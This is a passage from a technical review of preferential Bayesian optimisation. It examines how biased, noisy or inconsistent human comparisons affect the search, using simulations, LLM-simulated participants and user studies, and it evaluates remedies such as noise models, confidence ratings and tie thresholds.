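Kim describes the injected error as bias. In Kim's experiment on the Forrester and six-hump camel functions, an error rate of 1 per cent gave the best result, and the higher rates followed no clear order. Kim had expected 3 per cent to come second, but it did not.

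The conclusion that even minimal bias significantly harms the search goes well beyond these results, for four reasons:

- There was no run with a 0 per cent error rate, so the experiment can't show that a few wrong answers are worse than none.
- If each answer was wrong independently, about 37 per cent of the 100-question runs at the 1 per cent rate contained no wrong answers at all, compared with 5 per cent of the runs at the 3 per cent rate. The 1 per cent group may have come first mainly because about seven of its 20 runs were error-free.
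- With 20 runs per rate, two averages have to differ by about 0.6 of the standard deviation between runs before the difference is statistically significant. The jumbled order above 1 per cent could easily be chance.
- Kim defines regret using the best option the search has found, not the one the model would recommend. A run that tried the best option early would score zero even if the model later preferred something worse.

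More fundamentally, Kim's errors had no consistent direction, so they were noise rather than bias. Kim did not simulate anchoring or position bias, but lists them as subjects for later experiments with people.

The published result that Kim could not reproduce came from the hardest Ackley test in the qEUBO paper. The paper's original code gave the same result as Kim's, so a mistake in Kim's version is unlikely to be the cause. Different settings or software versions could explain the gap. Runs of what should be the same experiment differed by up to a factor of two, which could easily hide a modest effect of bias. Rerunning the unbiased case alongside the biased one is therefore a better way to measure that effect than relying on published figures.

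### A simulated user who never errs

In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns which game controller vibrations a person likes. Each vibration has four adjustable settings. The person compares 40 pairs and rates their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Before testing the system on people, they tested it on a simulated user who always picked the option with the higher true utility, with confidence proportional to the difference in true utility between the two options.

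The rank correlation between the learned and true utilities rose and then stabilised, while the expected information from each new question fell. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to check convergence "without human variability". The test is reasonable for that purpose, but it shows only that the software can learn from perfect answers. The expected information would fall in much the same way if the model were converging on g.

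The omission matters more because of the confidence ratings. The model assigns a noise scale of 9.0 to answers with a confidence of 1 and only 0.01 to answers with a confidence of 5, so it treats a very confident answer as almost certainly correct. The simulated user is never confidently wrong, but a biased person can be. In the brightness example, an image at 1.0 is truly better than one at 0.3 by 0.7, but the bias makes the image at 0.3 look better by 0.7. The person would choose the wrong image as confidently as if it really were better by that amount, and the model would give the mistake as much weight as a correct answer.

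Zhang and colleagues state that their model assumes stable preferences within a session and leaves out context, sensory adaptation, fatigue and careless answers. Most of these could produce directed errors, and a researcher could add any of them to the simulated user with a few lines of code.

### Can language models stand in for biased people?

Hand-written errors are only as realistic as the researcher's guess about how people make mistakes. Researchers can instead ask a language model to simulate the person, hoping it will reproduce human biases as well as preferences. Recent comparisons suggest that language models reproduce some of these biases and distort others.

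In the largest test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), 530 people in 52 countries talked to four language models side by side and ranked them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was then given a profile of each participant and did the same task. In one condition it ranked the conversations the participant had held, and in the other it held its own conversations and ranked those.

The simulated users recovered the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but were much worse at predicting individual preferences. Kirk and colleagues measured individual agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. τ was 0.22 when GPT-4o read the person's own conversations and 0.11 when GPT-4o held new ones. For comparison, the participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed at 0.57. Preferential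 Bayesian optimisation usually tries to learn what one person wants, so the individual figures matter more here than the averages.

Position bias differed even more. The four models appeared in random order, so the model in each position should have come first in 25 per cent of the rankings.

| Who ranked the models | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best | Last position's share of these two |
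|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, reading people's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% | 14% |

People slightly favoured the last position, but GPT-4o strongly favoured the first. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, because people saw four panels on a screen while GPT-4o read the conversations one after another.

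If the same push applied to a question with two options on random sides, the position-bias formula implies that it would shrink small estimated gaps by less than 1 per cent for people and by about 45 per cent for GPT-4o holding its own conversations. A researcher who relied on the simulated users would conclude that position bias was a serious problem and would get its direction wrong.

GPT-4o did share other tendencies with people. An extra 100 characters raised a model's odds of being ranked best by about 15 per cent, with no clear difference between the two. Both also rewarded flattery and excessive agreement to a similar degree. We can't tell from the rankings whether these are biases or real preferences, for the same reason that comparisons can't separate b from f.

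A smaller study found a similar problem. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked people and GPT-4o to edit summaries for a particular audience while an algorithm learned their style. When the audience was children, GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged 88. In the simulation, both learning algorithms beat a version that learned nothing. With people, only one algorithm improved significantly over the session, and the researchers doubt that result because its users appeared tired and mostly deleted sentences. They conclude that GPT-4o missed human biases and added its own. This evidence is suggestive at most, because only 30 people remained after exclusions and the task was editing rather than pairwise comparison.

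Using several language models would not necessarily help. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models predict survey answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. The models shared 58 per cent of the variance in their errors. Checking for disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all make. Zerhoudi used real human answers from seven of the countries to measure the shared bias, and correcting for it reduced the average error in the other five from 19 to 13 percentage points. The models predicted survey percentages, so these figures may not apply to pairwise comparisons.

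Both comparisons with individual participants used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a simple prompting method, not the best that simulation can do. Newer models may imitate people more closely, but even a perfect imitation would answer according to the person's apparent utility, g, and leave f unknown. The researcher would lose the main advantage of a simulation, being able to calculate the true regret. Language models could still suggest realistic shapes for b, which a researcher could check against human data and then add to a known f.

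### A simulation that would isolate bias

Neither Kim, nor Astudillo and colleagues, nor Zhang and colleagues included a user with directed errors. To separate the effect of bias from that of wrong answers in general, a simulation needs three kinds of user with the same f. The table shows how this would work in the brightness example.

| Simulated user | Rule for answering | Wrong answers on random pairs | Best option according to unlimited answers | Regret on f |
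|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Picks the higher f | 0% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Undirected error | Picks the higher f, but reverses a random 14% of answers | 14% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Directed error | Picks the higher f(x) − 2x | 14% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last two users make equally many mistakes, so any long-run difference between them comes from the direction of their errors. When the errors are undirected, 0.7 still wins 86 per cent of its comparisons with each rival, so more questions help. The user with directed error always chooses 0.6 over 0.7, and more questions only make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

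Equal overall error rates do not make the comparison completely fair, because the biased user errs only when the true gap is below 1.6, while the undirected user's random reversals can occur at gaps of up to 4.9. A stricter comparison would give both users the same error rate at each gap size. This is possible because, averaged over all pairs with a given gap, the biased user is wrong less than half the time.

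Error rates are harder to keep equal when the search method selects the pairs to compare. Lin and colleagues replaced their fixed error rate with probit noise, aiming for 10 per cent errors among the best tenth of designs, but the actual rates ranged from 3.0 to 20.1 per cent. On a car-cab design problem, the same noise setting produced 7.3 per cent errors with one search method and 17.9 per cent with another, probably because some methods select closer pairs.

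The drift would be larger with directed error, since the biased user gets every pair between 0.6 and 0.7 wrong. A researcher could deal with this by running the simulation twice. In the first run, all three users would answer the same fixed list of pairs, which keeps the error rates equal and tests the model alone. In the second, the search would choose the pairs, and the researcher would report the actual error rates alongside the regret.

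Simulations need to include a user who makes no errors, because a search can stall even without bias, and a researcher could otherwise mistake the stall for an effect of bias. Astudillo and colleagues prove that this can happen with expected improvement, using an example with four options. The worst option plays no further part, and another has a known utility of 0. The other two have utilities of either 1 and ½ or −½ and −1, so they are both better than the known option or both worse. Expected improvement always compares these two with each other, because there seems to be nothing to learn from the known option. These comparisons never show whether either one beats the known option, so the search keeps recommending the known option. If the probability that both are better is 0.3, the expected regret stays at 0.3 however many comparisons the search makes.

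A simulation should score all three users on f, at the option the model recommends, after several different numbers of questions. The ordinary mean of regret and the share of runs that end at a wrong peak would show failures that an average of logarithms can hide. If regret has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, a researcher needs about 63 runs for each kind of user, about three times as many as Kim used, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

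## What happens when real people make the comparisons?

When real people make the comparisons, nobody can score a recommendation on f. Asking people whether they like the recommendation doesn't solve this, because they judge it with the same biases that shaped their answers. Researchers therefore use substitutes for f, most of which would miss a feature bias.

### Measuring without a known utility

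One substitute is to ask the same question twice. If x beats y with probability p, the person gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the brightness example, 0.7 beats 0.6 in 69 per cent of comparisons without the bias and in 31 per cent with it, but the two answers agree 57 per cent of the time in both cases. Repeating questions therefore shows how noisy the answers are, but not whether the more frequent answer is right.

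Repeated comparisons can expose position bias if the options swap sides the second time. Without this bias, someone who finds two options equally good should pick the same option both times in half of the repeats. If the left side gains c = s, this falls to 27 per cent, because the person tends to pick the same side both times and so switches options.

Researchers can also count cycles. Someone who answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Noise causes some cycles even when a person has a stable utility function, in about 4 per cent of sets when neighbouring options differ by s. A much higher rate suggests that the person's criterion changes between questions.

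Another approach is to give the person a known target, such as a reference image to match or a list of scores for possible outcomes. In a blind comparison, the person chooses between the recommendation and some alternatives without knowing which is which. The easiest substitute is to ask the person how satisfied they are.

| Substitute for f | What it can reveal | Result for a person biased towards darker images |
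|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Noise, and position bias if the sides swap | 0.6 against 0.7 gives the same agreement as without the bias |
| Cycles | Changing criteria | Nothing unusual, because g is a utility function |
| Known target | Regret | A regret of 0.1, if the bias also affects judgments of the target |
| Blind comparison | Whether the recommendation seems better than the alternatives | 0.6 beats 0.7 in 69% of comparisons |
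| Reported satisfaction | Whether the result seems good enough | Higher satisfaction with 0.6 than with 0.7 |

Only the known target would reveal this bias, because it replaces the person's taste with a goal that someone else can check.

### A 3D tool that rarely satisfied its users

In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of failure with real users. They built a tool for 3D artists to simplify models by removing as many polygons as possible without spoiling the models' appearance. Nine parameters control the simplification. In each round, the artist saw four variants and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or 0 if its geometry was faulty. The software turned four different ratings into six pairwise relations and used preferential Bayesian optimisation to choose the next four variants.

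Two professional artists used the tool in their daily work for three months and completed 549 sessions. In 415 of these, they stopped after the first round without asking for optimisation. The researchers do not report how many of those sessions ended because a first variant was already good enough. Of the 134 sessions that used the optimiser, only 16 (12 per cent) ended with a satisfactory result. These 134 lasted about four rounds on average, and the longest lasted 23.

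The team then ran a laboratory study with 20 people, 16 of whom had no experience in 3D modelling. Each person simplified five objects, including a teapot and a cow, once with the wireframe visible and once without. Sessions could last at most 11 rounds. Of the 200 sessions, 97 ended with a satisfactory result.

Ratings should rise during a successful search, so Ou and colleagues looked for trends in the 79 laboratory sessions that lasted at least four rounds. In 36 of them, the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. Of the other 43, only four showed a significant rise in the average rating. The researchers conclude that neither the ratings nor the models improved over the rounds.

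But the trend test is weak evidence for this because the sessions were short. Even if the average rating rose in every one of four rounds, the two-sided p-value would be 0.08, which is not significant. The test also left out sessions that succeeded within three rounds, so a higher share of the remaining ones were difficult. Ratings can stay flat while the variants improve if people raise their standards as they go.

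The interviews with the two artists gave more direct evidence of inconsistency. In one round, an artist rated two identical versions of a head 4 and 1. In another, two versions of a cylinder were almost the same, and the artist gave the lower rating to the one with fewer polygons and better symmetry. He explained that the other version handled the difficult inner edges better, although both had similar defects there. In a third case, the artist gave all four versions of a wheel a 5, not noticing that one had faulty geometry on the back.

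### Anchoring, or something simpler?

Ou and colleagues attribute such cases largely to heuristics, including anchoring, and to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They acknowledge that their data show correlations, not causes. They suggest comparing the artists with simulated users whose noise is controlled, but they did not do this themselves. Noise, drift and the limits of the optimiser could explain much of what they saw.

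The artist's different ratings for the two identical heads are consistent with the probit model, which gives each of two options with equal utility an even chance of winning. The optimiser received only the order, so the three-point difference between the ratings did not affect it. The contradiction arose with a different variant, rated 3, which lost to one copy of the head and beat the other. Noise produces this kind of contradiction when options are similar in quality.

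The artist said that his ratings depended heavily on what he had seen before, which gives some support for anchoring. He also tended to rate one variant in every round as terrible. If earlier variants make him harsher towards all four new ones, the shift cancels when the software converts ratings to relations. His habit of rating one variant as terrible does affect the relations, but it acts like noise unless that variant tends to have the same features each time.

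A researcher could test for anchoring by starting the same person on the same object with different sets of random variants and checking whether the final choice depends on the starting set. In the laboratory study, each person worked on every object twice, but Ou and colleagues do not report whether the two results agreed.

The same artist said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because he had switched to a different objective, such as better visual quality with less reduction. This is more direct evidence of drift than the unconfirmed suspicion in the block-pushing study, but it is still one person's recollection.

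Loss aversion is harder to establish. It would make people cling to a result they already have, but the tool apparently didn't let them return to earlier results, since the researchers propose adding that option. One artist said that "it gets frustrating to see the more flawed output" after a partly good result. This frustration could be loss aversion or a reasonable response to an optimiser that sometimes shows people worse options as it explores.

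The wheel is the best candidate for a feature bias. The tool displayed models from a preset camera angle, so an artist in a hurry could regularly miss damage on the back. The comparisons would then consistently overstate the utility of variants with hidden damage. There is also an independent standard here, because faulty geometry is a defect whatever the artist's taste. But this is a single example, and the researchers did not count how often it happened.

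Four rounds give the optimiser only 16 variants and at most 24 pairwise relations for a problem with nine parameters. The qEUBO simulations would have used 186 questions for a problem of this size. At least 24 of the 103 unsuccessful laboratory sessions must have ended within three rounds, because only 79 sessions reached a fourth. Even a perfectly consistent person could easily fail to find a good result in so few rounds.

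Converting an artist's ratings to relations can also spread a mistake about one variant to all three of its relations, which a standard preference model treats as independent answers. If four variants are equally good, each has a 1 in 4 chance of coming last and losing all three comparisons. If the answers were independent, the chance would be 1 in 8. The model is therefore too confident about variants that lose every comparison in a round.

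Some of the artists' models, which were more complex than the laboratory objects, may also have had no acceptable setting of the nine parameters. The higher success rate in the laboratory fits this explanation, but it also fits the researchers' suggestion that people with less expertise are easier to satisfy. So the study is good evidence that searches with real people often fail, but it does not show that systematic bias was the main cause.

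### Six ways to ask for an opinion

If inconsistent answers are part of the problem, the question format might matter. Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six formats in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026). They wrote the paper in 2022, so its methods are older than its publication date suggests.

One group of participants judged automatic summaries of news articles, and another judged colour changes to photos. The summariser had four adjustable settings and the photo tool had five. The researchers collected data from 635 people and kept 360 after checks that included a minimum time per round, leaving 30 people for each combination of task and interface. Because the checks removed people who answered very quickly, the study provides little evidence about careless users.

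Each participant worked on three articles or three photos. The first four rounds used quasi-random settings. From the fifth round, an optimiser chose the settings and the participant could stop when satisfied, with a limit of 20 rounds. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

| What the participant did | How the software chose the next options |
|---|---|
| Rated one option on a slider | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
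| Picked the better of two options, or neither | EUBO |
| Rated several options on separate sliders | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
| Ranked several options without ties | EUBO, extended to rankings |
| Ranked several options with ties allowed | EUBO, extended to rankings |
| Placed several options on a scale from terrible to excellent | EUBO, extended to rankings |

The optimisers differed, so the effect of the question is hard to separate from the effect of the search. Ou and colleagues found that all the optimisers beat random search on four standard functions, but that does not establish that they are equally good.

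The hypotheses had mixed results:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two options works better than rating one | People needed fewer rounds in both tasks. Satisfaction did not differ for photos, and the paper is inconsistent about summaries |
| Rating several options works better than rating one | People needed fewer rounds, but were not significantly more satisfied |
| Ranking several options works better than choosing between two | People were more satisfied for photos. The paper is inconsistent about summaries |
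| Ranking several options works better than rating them | No significant difference in time, rounds or satisfaction |
| Allowing ties works better than forbidding them | No significant difference in time, rounds or satisfaction, but people ranking summaries chose "I don't know" more often when they could not declare a tie |
| The labelled scale works better than choosing between two options or the other formats with several options | No consistent gain in satisfaction. The learned utility was higher for photos, and the paper is inconsistent about summaries |

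The inconsistencies affect the conclusions. For summaries, the paper's text gives an average satisfaction of 64 out of 100 for choosing between two options and 74 for ranking with ties. The statistical estimates in its table imply about 69 and 59, which reverses the order. The text also reports a higher learned utility for the labelled scale than for choosing between two options, but the table shows a lower one. The photo results do not have these contradictions, so they are better evidence for the labelled scale.

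Even there, the learned utility is the model's own estimate, which can rise just because the model has more answers, as the outstanding options showed. An interface that collects more relations per round could therefore lead to a higher learned utility without producing a better photo.

Part of the saving in rounds also arises because a person who rates one option at a time sees only one new result per round and needs extra rounds to make up for this.

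The researchers also measured properties of the summaries and photos. They recorded each summary's length and four scores of how closely its wording matched a summary written by a person. According to the table, the summaries became shorter over the rounds, but none of the four scores changed significantly. The photos changed in brightness, contrast, colour temperature and tint. These changes show that the photos moved in a consistent direction, but not that each person liked them better.

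Ou and colleagues count a search as successful if at least one of these measures improves. With five independent measures and a 5 per cent significance level, at least one would change significantly by chance 23 per cent of the time.

Average satisfaction was above the midpoint of the scale for every interface and both tasks. The 3D tool did much worse, although its users were presumably as prone to anchoring and inconsistency. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the measures of success differed, but it gives some support to the idea that the nine-parameter problem was too hard for such short sessions.

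Short sessions may have limited this study too. A typical summary session with the labelled scale lasted about seven rounds, according to the study's fitted model. The options in the first four rounds were quasi-random, so the optimiser chose them in only about three. The researchers discuss cycles and repeated questions but measured neither, and no participant compared the final result with an alternative in a blind test. We therefore learn more from the study about which interfaces people like than about whether the searches found what each person wanted.

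### Does satisfaction track quality?

Both studies let people stop when they were satisfied. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", or accepting the first option that is good enough. Satisficing can end a search at the wrong option even if every answer is unbiased, because the person may stop before the search reaches the best region.

Suppose each round shows a person four random options whose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the optimiser learns nothing between rounds. Someone who accepts any option at least one standard deviation above average stops after two rounds on average, with an option of quality 1.6. Someone who requires two standard deviations needs about 11 rounds and ends with an option of quality 2.4. If experts differ only in having higher standards on the same scale, they should therefore take longer and get better results.

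Ou and colleagues expected experts to get better results and be more satisfied with them. They tested this with 60 people, 20 for each of three tasks: summarising text, enhancing photos and simplifying 3D models. Participants ranked four variants per round and stopped when they were satisfied. The researchers grouped them by their expertise relative to the other participants.

The experienced participants needed more rounds than the novices to reach the same level on the study's quality measures. The novices were also significantly more satisfied, so satisfaction did not correspond to measured quality across participants.

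The researchers attribute this to the search having already reached the best available trade-offs. In 3D simplification, for example, a model with fewer polygons usually looks worse, so beyond a certain point, polygon count or appearance can improve only if the other gets worse. Experts then kept looking for different compromises while overall quality stayed the same.

The quality measures may also not have captured what the experts were looking for. Word-overlap measures cannot detect every flaw in a summary, and an expert may care about the flow of edges on a 3D model, which a general image-similarity score does not capture. If so, the experts could have had good reason to be dissatisfied, and some novices may have accepted results with flaws they could not see.

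The sample was too small to show that quality was equal across the three expertise groups. If the groups were about the same size, each had roughly seven people per task, and a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more. The finding about satisfaction is firmer because the researchers did detect a difference.

The study of the 3D tool showed a similar pattern. Variants that the two professional artists rated as good had lost 82 per cent of their polygons on average, compared with 61 per cent for those the laboratory participants rated as good. The models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

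This makes satisfaction a poor stopping signal when nobody else checks the result. Whether someone clicks "I'm satisfied" depends on the option, their standards and their ability to notice faults. Dissatisfaction is also ambiguous. An expert may reject the best available option because they hoped for something better.

### A search that worked

In the robot mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues, the correct preferences were known in advance because each of ten participants gave eight targets on the floor different scores from 2 to 9 before the comparisons began. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it had to learn from comparisons which shots the person preferred.

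Each participant answered 50 questions. The researchers used 15 answers to train each of three methods and the remaining five to test the methods' predictions. The main method used a Gaussian process and chose its questions to gain as much information as possible. The second also used a Gaussian process but asked random questions. The third chose informative questions but assumed that utility was a linear function of speed and angle. The researchers shuffled the questions, and at the end participants rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9, also in shuffled order.

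| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The main method was significantly better than both rivals on both measures. With 15 answers and only two settings to adjust, a Gaussian process can evidently learn enough from real people to produce a good shot.

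The task left little room for bias, so this result does not show that the method copes with it. Participants had written down the scores in advance and could see where the ball landed, so they could often answer by checking which target was worth more. The artists using the 3D tool had no such list and had to weigh several kinds of quality against each other.

The prediction scores can't rule out bias either, because the test answers came from the same people. The scores of the targets hit by the final shots would have measured regret directly. Bıyık and colleagues instead report the participants' ratings, which depend on how each person uses the scale.

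### Inconsistent answers or a wrong final option?

The 3D study contains clear examples of inconsistent answers, such as the two ratings for the same head. Most of its optimised sessions also ended badly, but the participants knew they had not found a good result. This differs from a biased search that stops at a slightly wrong option without anyone noticing. The damaged wheel is closer to that case, since the artist gave it the top rating, but Ou and colleagues do not say whether he used that version in the end.

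The study of six interfaces does not directly show either kind of failure, because it measured satisfaction and learned utility without an independent standard for each person. In the expertise study, novices stopped earlier than experts, but the available measures did not show that novices stopped at worse options.

The linear model in the mini-golf study produced the clearest wrong final options. A linear function always has its maximum at the edge of the range, so the model could not recommend a target in the middle even if the participant had scored it highest. This error came from the model's assumption about the shape of utility and could occur even if the participants' answers were unbiased.

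None of these studies shows that systematic bias in people's answers led a Gaussian process to a confident but wrong recommendation. They could hardly have shown this, because the tasks with the most room for bias had no known best option, and there was little room for bias in the task with known scores.

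## Which remedies help, and what can they not correct?

A designer who suspects that people's answers contain more than random noise can change the likelihood, ask for more than a choice, change the questions, or use evidence from outside the comparisons. Each remedy helps with some errors. But comparisons provide information only about the sum f + b, so they cannot correct a stable feature bias without outside evidence or an assumption about its form.

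### Likelihoods that expect more kinds of error

The simplest change allows for careless answers. If a share ε of answers is random, x beats y with probability

(1 − ε)Φ((f(x) − f(y))/s) + ε/2

Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are random. An option that is better by 3s then wins 97.4 per cent of the time. From this win rate, the standard model estimates a gap of 1.94s, while the corrected likelihood, with ε = 0.05, recovers the true 3s. Gaps of 4s and 6s still produce almost identical win rates, so the corrected model's estimates of such gaps remain uncertain, but this is better than a confident estimate that is too small.

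The correction does not reduce feature bias. In the packaging example, A is truly better by 0.5 but looks worse by 0.3. With 5 per cent random answers, the standard model estimates the gap at −0.28 and the corrected model at −0.30. The corrected estimate is slightly further from the true gap because it is closer to the apparent one.

Noise can also differ between options, which can make a good option that is hard to judge look worse than a lesser one that is easy to judge. Dividing each gap by the right noise scale would fix this, but that scale can't be determined from the answers alone. A win rate of 98 per cent fits a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 4 with a noise scale of 2.

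Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Anchor-Based Heteroscedastic Noise for Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, a retitled version of the paper that criticised the assumption of equal noise, get the missing information from the person. Before the search, the person names a few examples that they can judge reliably. The paper calls these "anchors", though they have nothing to do with anchoring bias. The noise variance of an option x is then

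σ²(x) = a · exp(−q(x))

where q(x) is high when many anchors lie near x, and a sets the overall level. The variance for a pair is the sum of the two options' variances. The acquisition function also subtracts a penalty for noise, which steers the search towards options that the person can judge.

Sinaga and colleagues tested three such acquisition functions on standard test functions and on real preferences for 100 kinds of sushi and 85 kinds of candy. Their main score was true utility minus ten times the estimated noise, and the new rules usually improved it. Part of that gain follows from the design, because the rules penalise noise with the same weight. On utility alone, Sinaga and colleagues describe the new rules as competitive for sushi and two of the test functions. Two of the three rules beat the standard ones on candy, but only one stayed clearly competitive on a test function with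 six inputs.

A noise map changes how much each answer counts but not which option it favours. It could even worsen a bias towards familiar options, because a person's anchors will probably lie among the options they overrate, and the noise penalty will draw the search there.

Models that permit cycles have a similar limit. A person with a feature bias gives answers that contain no cycles except those caused by noise. Chau and colleagues fit a function of the pair, and with enough data that function would equal g(x) − g(y). Benavoli and Azzimonti instead allow a person to have several conflicting utilities. This suits someone who judges chairs by looks in one question and comfort in the next, but somebody still has to decide how much each utility should count in the final recommendation.

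### Asking people how sure they are

People tend to be less sure when two options seem close, so a confidence rating adds information to their choice. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) propose uncertainty-unified preference learning, which records one of four confidence levels with every answer and gives each level its own noise scale in the probit likelihood.

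They set the scales by how far a single answer should separate two utilities. A "very confident" answer should produce the largest gap that one answer can, a "confident" answer two-thirds of it, an "uncertain" answer one-third, and a "very uncertain" answer almost none. The table applies this rule to a gap with a prior variance of 1.

| Confidence | Estimated gap after one answer | Noise scale that produces it |
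|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Confident | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Uncertain | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| Very uncertain | 0.001 | about 800 |

Even the most confident answers don't get a noise scale near zero, because the Laplace approximation would then underestimate the gap. It takes the most probable gap as its estimate, and when there is almost no noise, even a tiny gap is enough to explain the answer. With a noise scale of 0.01, the estimated gap would be only 0.04, although the exact posterior mean would be 0.80. Peng and colleagues therefore use only the range of noise scales in which more noise means a smaller estimated gap.

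Zhang and colleagues also use the Laplace approximation. They give the most confident answers the smallest noise scale and add a small constant to account for other sources of variation. If the noise is too close to zero, a single confident answer could separate the estimates for two vibrations less than a hesitant answer would.

People also use confidence scales differently. In an experiment from *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025), participants touched two surfaces, reported which felt rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The model learned from both the choices and the ratings. One participant gave the top rating 48 per cent of the time and never rated below 3, while the others spread their ratings more evenly. The paper suggests that a calibration stage could be important.

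Peng and colleagues include such a stage. They show the person pairs of options with utilities from a made-up function, ask the person to imagine these utilities are their own, and record which confidence level they choose. The software then adjusts the four noise scales to that person. The researchers report that their method predicted significantly more accurately than three rival methods in three simulated tasks, and that it achieved good accuracy and user ratings in studies with people.

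Calibration shows what someone means by "confident", but it doesn't test whether their judgments are right. In the brightness example, 0.7 is better than 0.5 by 0.4, but a person biased towards darker images sees no difference between them and would report that they are very uncertain. Their confidence follows the apparent gap, so the ratings mainly help the model learn g from fewer questions.

### Differences too small to notice

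When people can't tell two options apart, forcing them to choose adds a coin toss to the data. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* lets them answer "no difference" instead. The model assumes that the person gives this answer whenever the noisy difference between the utilities is smaller than a threshold δ. With Δ for the true gap f(x) − f(y), the probabilities are

P(x wins) = Φ((Δ − δ)/s)

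P(no difference) = Φ((δ − Δ)/s) − Φ((−δ − Δ)/s)

If δ is half of s, the person answers "no difference" 38 per cent of the time when two options are equally good, but only 6 per cent of the time when their utilities differ by 2s. The software estimates δ along with the utilities.

The researchers tested the method on seven standard functions, with 30 runs of 30 questions each. The table shows the average regret of the recommended option for the three smoothest functions, which they consider most like human preferences, and for Ackley, which has many local peaks.

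| Function | "No difference" on random pairs | Regret with EUBO | Regret without the threshold | Regret with the threshold | Pairs in the right order, without and with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 82% and 90% |
| Six-hump camel | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 78% and 84% |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 92% and 99% |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 | 80% and 89% |

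The version with the threshold had the lowest average regret on all seven functions, and its advantage was statistically significant on six. The test favoured this version, however, because the simulated users followed exactly the rule that the model assumes. When the simulated users always had a definite preference, EUBO had the lowest regret. The threshold began to help once about 10 per cent of random pairs seemed equal to the users.

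Adding the threshold to the likelihood wasn't enough. Two versions with the same likelihood that chose questions by a standard rule had regrets of 0.047 and 0.039 on Branin, worse than EUBO. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing pairs whose difference is close to the smallest the person can notice.

The researchers also ran the method on a machine that turns powdered ingredients into plant-based meat substitutes. Three operators compared each new sample with the one before it while the software adjusted temperature, water feed and screw speed. After 30 rounds, all three were satisfied with the recommended settings. Each then tried one to four alternatives by hand and preferred none of them. The operators judged these alternatives themselves, so any feature bias in their earlier answers would also have affected this check. The researchers say the result does not establish that the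 settings were the best possible.

Each sample was compared only with its neighbours in time, so small order effects could add up. The paper acknowledges that its model omits order and carry-over effects. Suppose the newer sample always gains 0.1s, perhaps because it is warmer. The last sample in a chain of 30 would then appear 2.9s better relative to the first than it really is, unless the kernel links settings from different parts of the chain and so exposes the inconsistency.

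The threshold doesn't remove feature bias, though it can lessen the harm. In the brightness example, someone with a threshold of 0.15 and almost no noise can't tell 0.6 from any brightness between about 0.48 and 0.72. This range includes the true best, 0.7, so software that displayed the whole range would show it. But the model would still recommend 0.6, the centre of the range.

### Asking better questions

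Randomising which option appears on the left protects against position bias, but the split can be uneven in a short session. In ten comparisons of the same pair, there is a 34 per cent chance that the same option appears on the left at least seven times, which is enough to reverse the order of a close pair. Showing each pair equally often in each order avoids this imbalance.

Comparing items in both positions also lets the model estimate the position bias. Suppose x is better than y by 0.5s and being on the left adds s to an item's apparent value. Then x wins 93 per cent of comparisons when it is on the left and 31 per cent when it is on the right, which correspond to apparent gaps of 1.5s and −0.5s. Half the sum of these gaps is the true gap, 0.5s, and half the difference is the position bias, s.

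The same calculation works for a familiarity bonus that goes to the current best option, as long as both options take a turn as the current best. In most searches this wouldn't happen on its own, because an option that loses rarely becomes the current best, so the designer would have to schedule such questions deliberately.

An "I don't know" answer is harder to interpret than a tie. If people give it because the options seem equally good, the three-answer model applies. But they may give it because one option is unfamiliar, and treating the answer as a tie would then pull that option's estimate towards the other option's. Leaving the answer out is safer, as long as people's decision to skip doesn't depend on which option they would have chosen. Either way, the benefit may be small, since allowing ties made no significant difference to satisfaction in the six-interface study.

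Repeating pairs late in a session can reveal a change of aim. Ou and colleagues note that people may change their objective during a search even when they only have to compare two options. If a person's preference for A by s turned into an equally strong preference for B, their early and late answers about this pair would agree only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if nothing had changed. With 20 such pairs, that means about five agreements instead of 15. The model could then give less weight to the early answers. However, 20 repeats use up much of a session of a few dozen questions.

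Forced exploration reserves some questions for regions that the search would otherwise ignore. In the earlier example, R's region is better than L by s, but the person mistakenly picks L in the first question. If the software then presents five more comparisons between L and options near R, R's region comes out ahead 82 per cent of the time and level with L another 15 per cent.

A feature bias can make this remedy fail. If the bias makes L look better than R by 0.2s, the same five comparisons put R's region ahead only 10 per cent of the time, and more comparisons reduce that percentage further.

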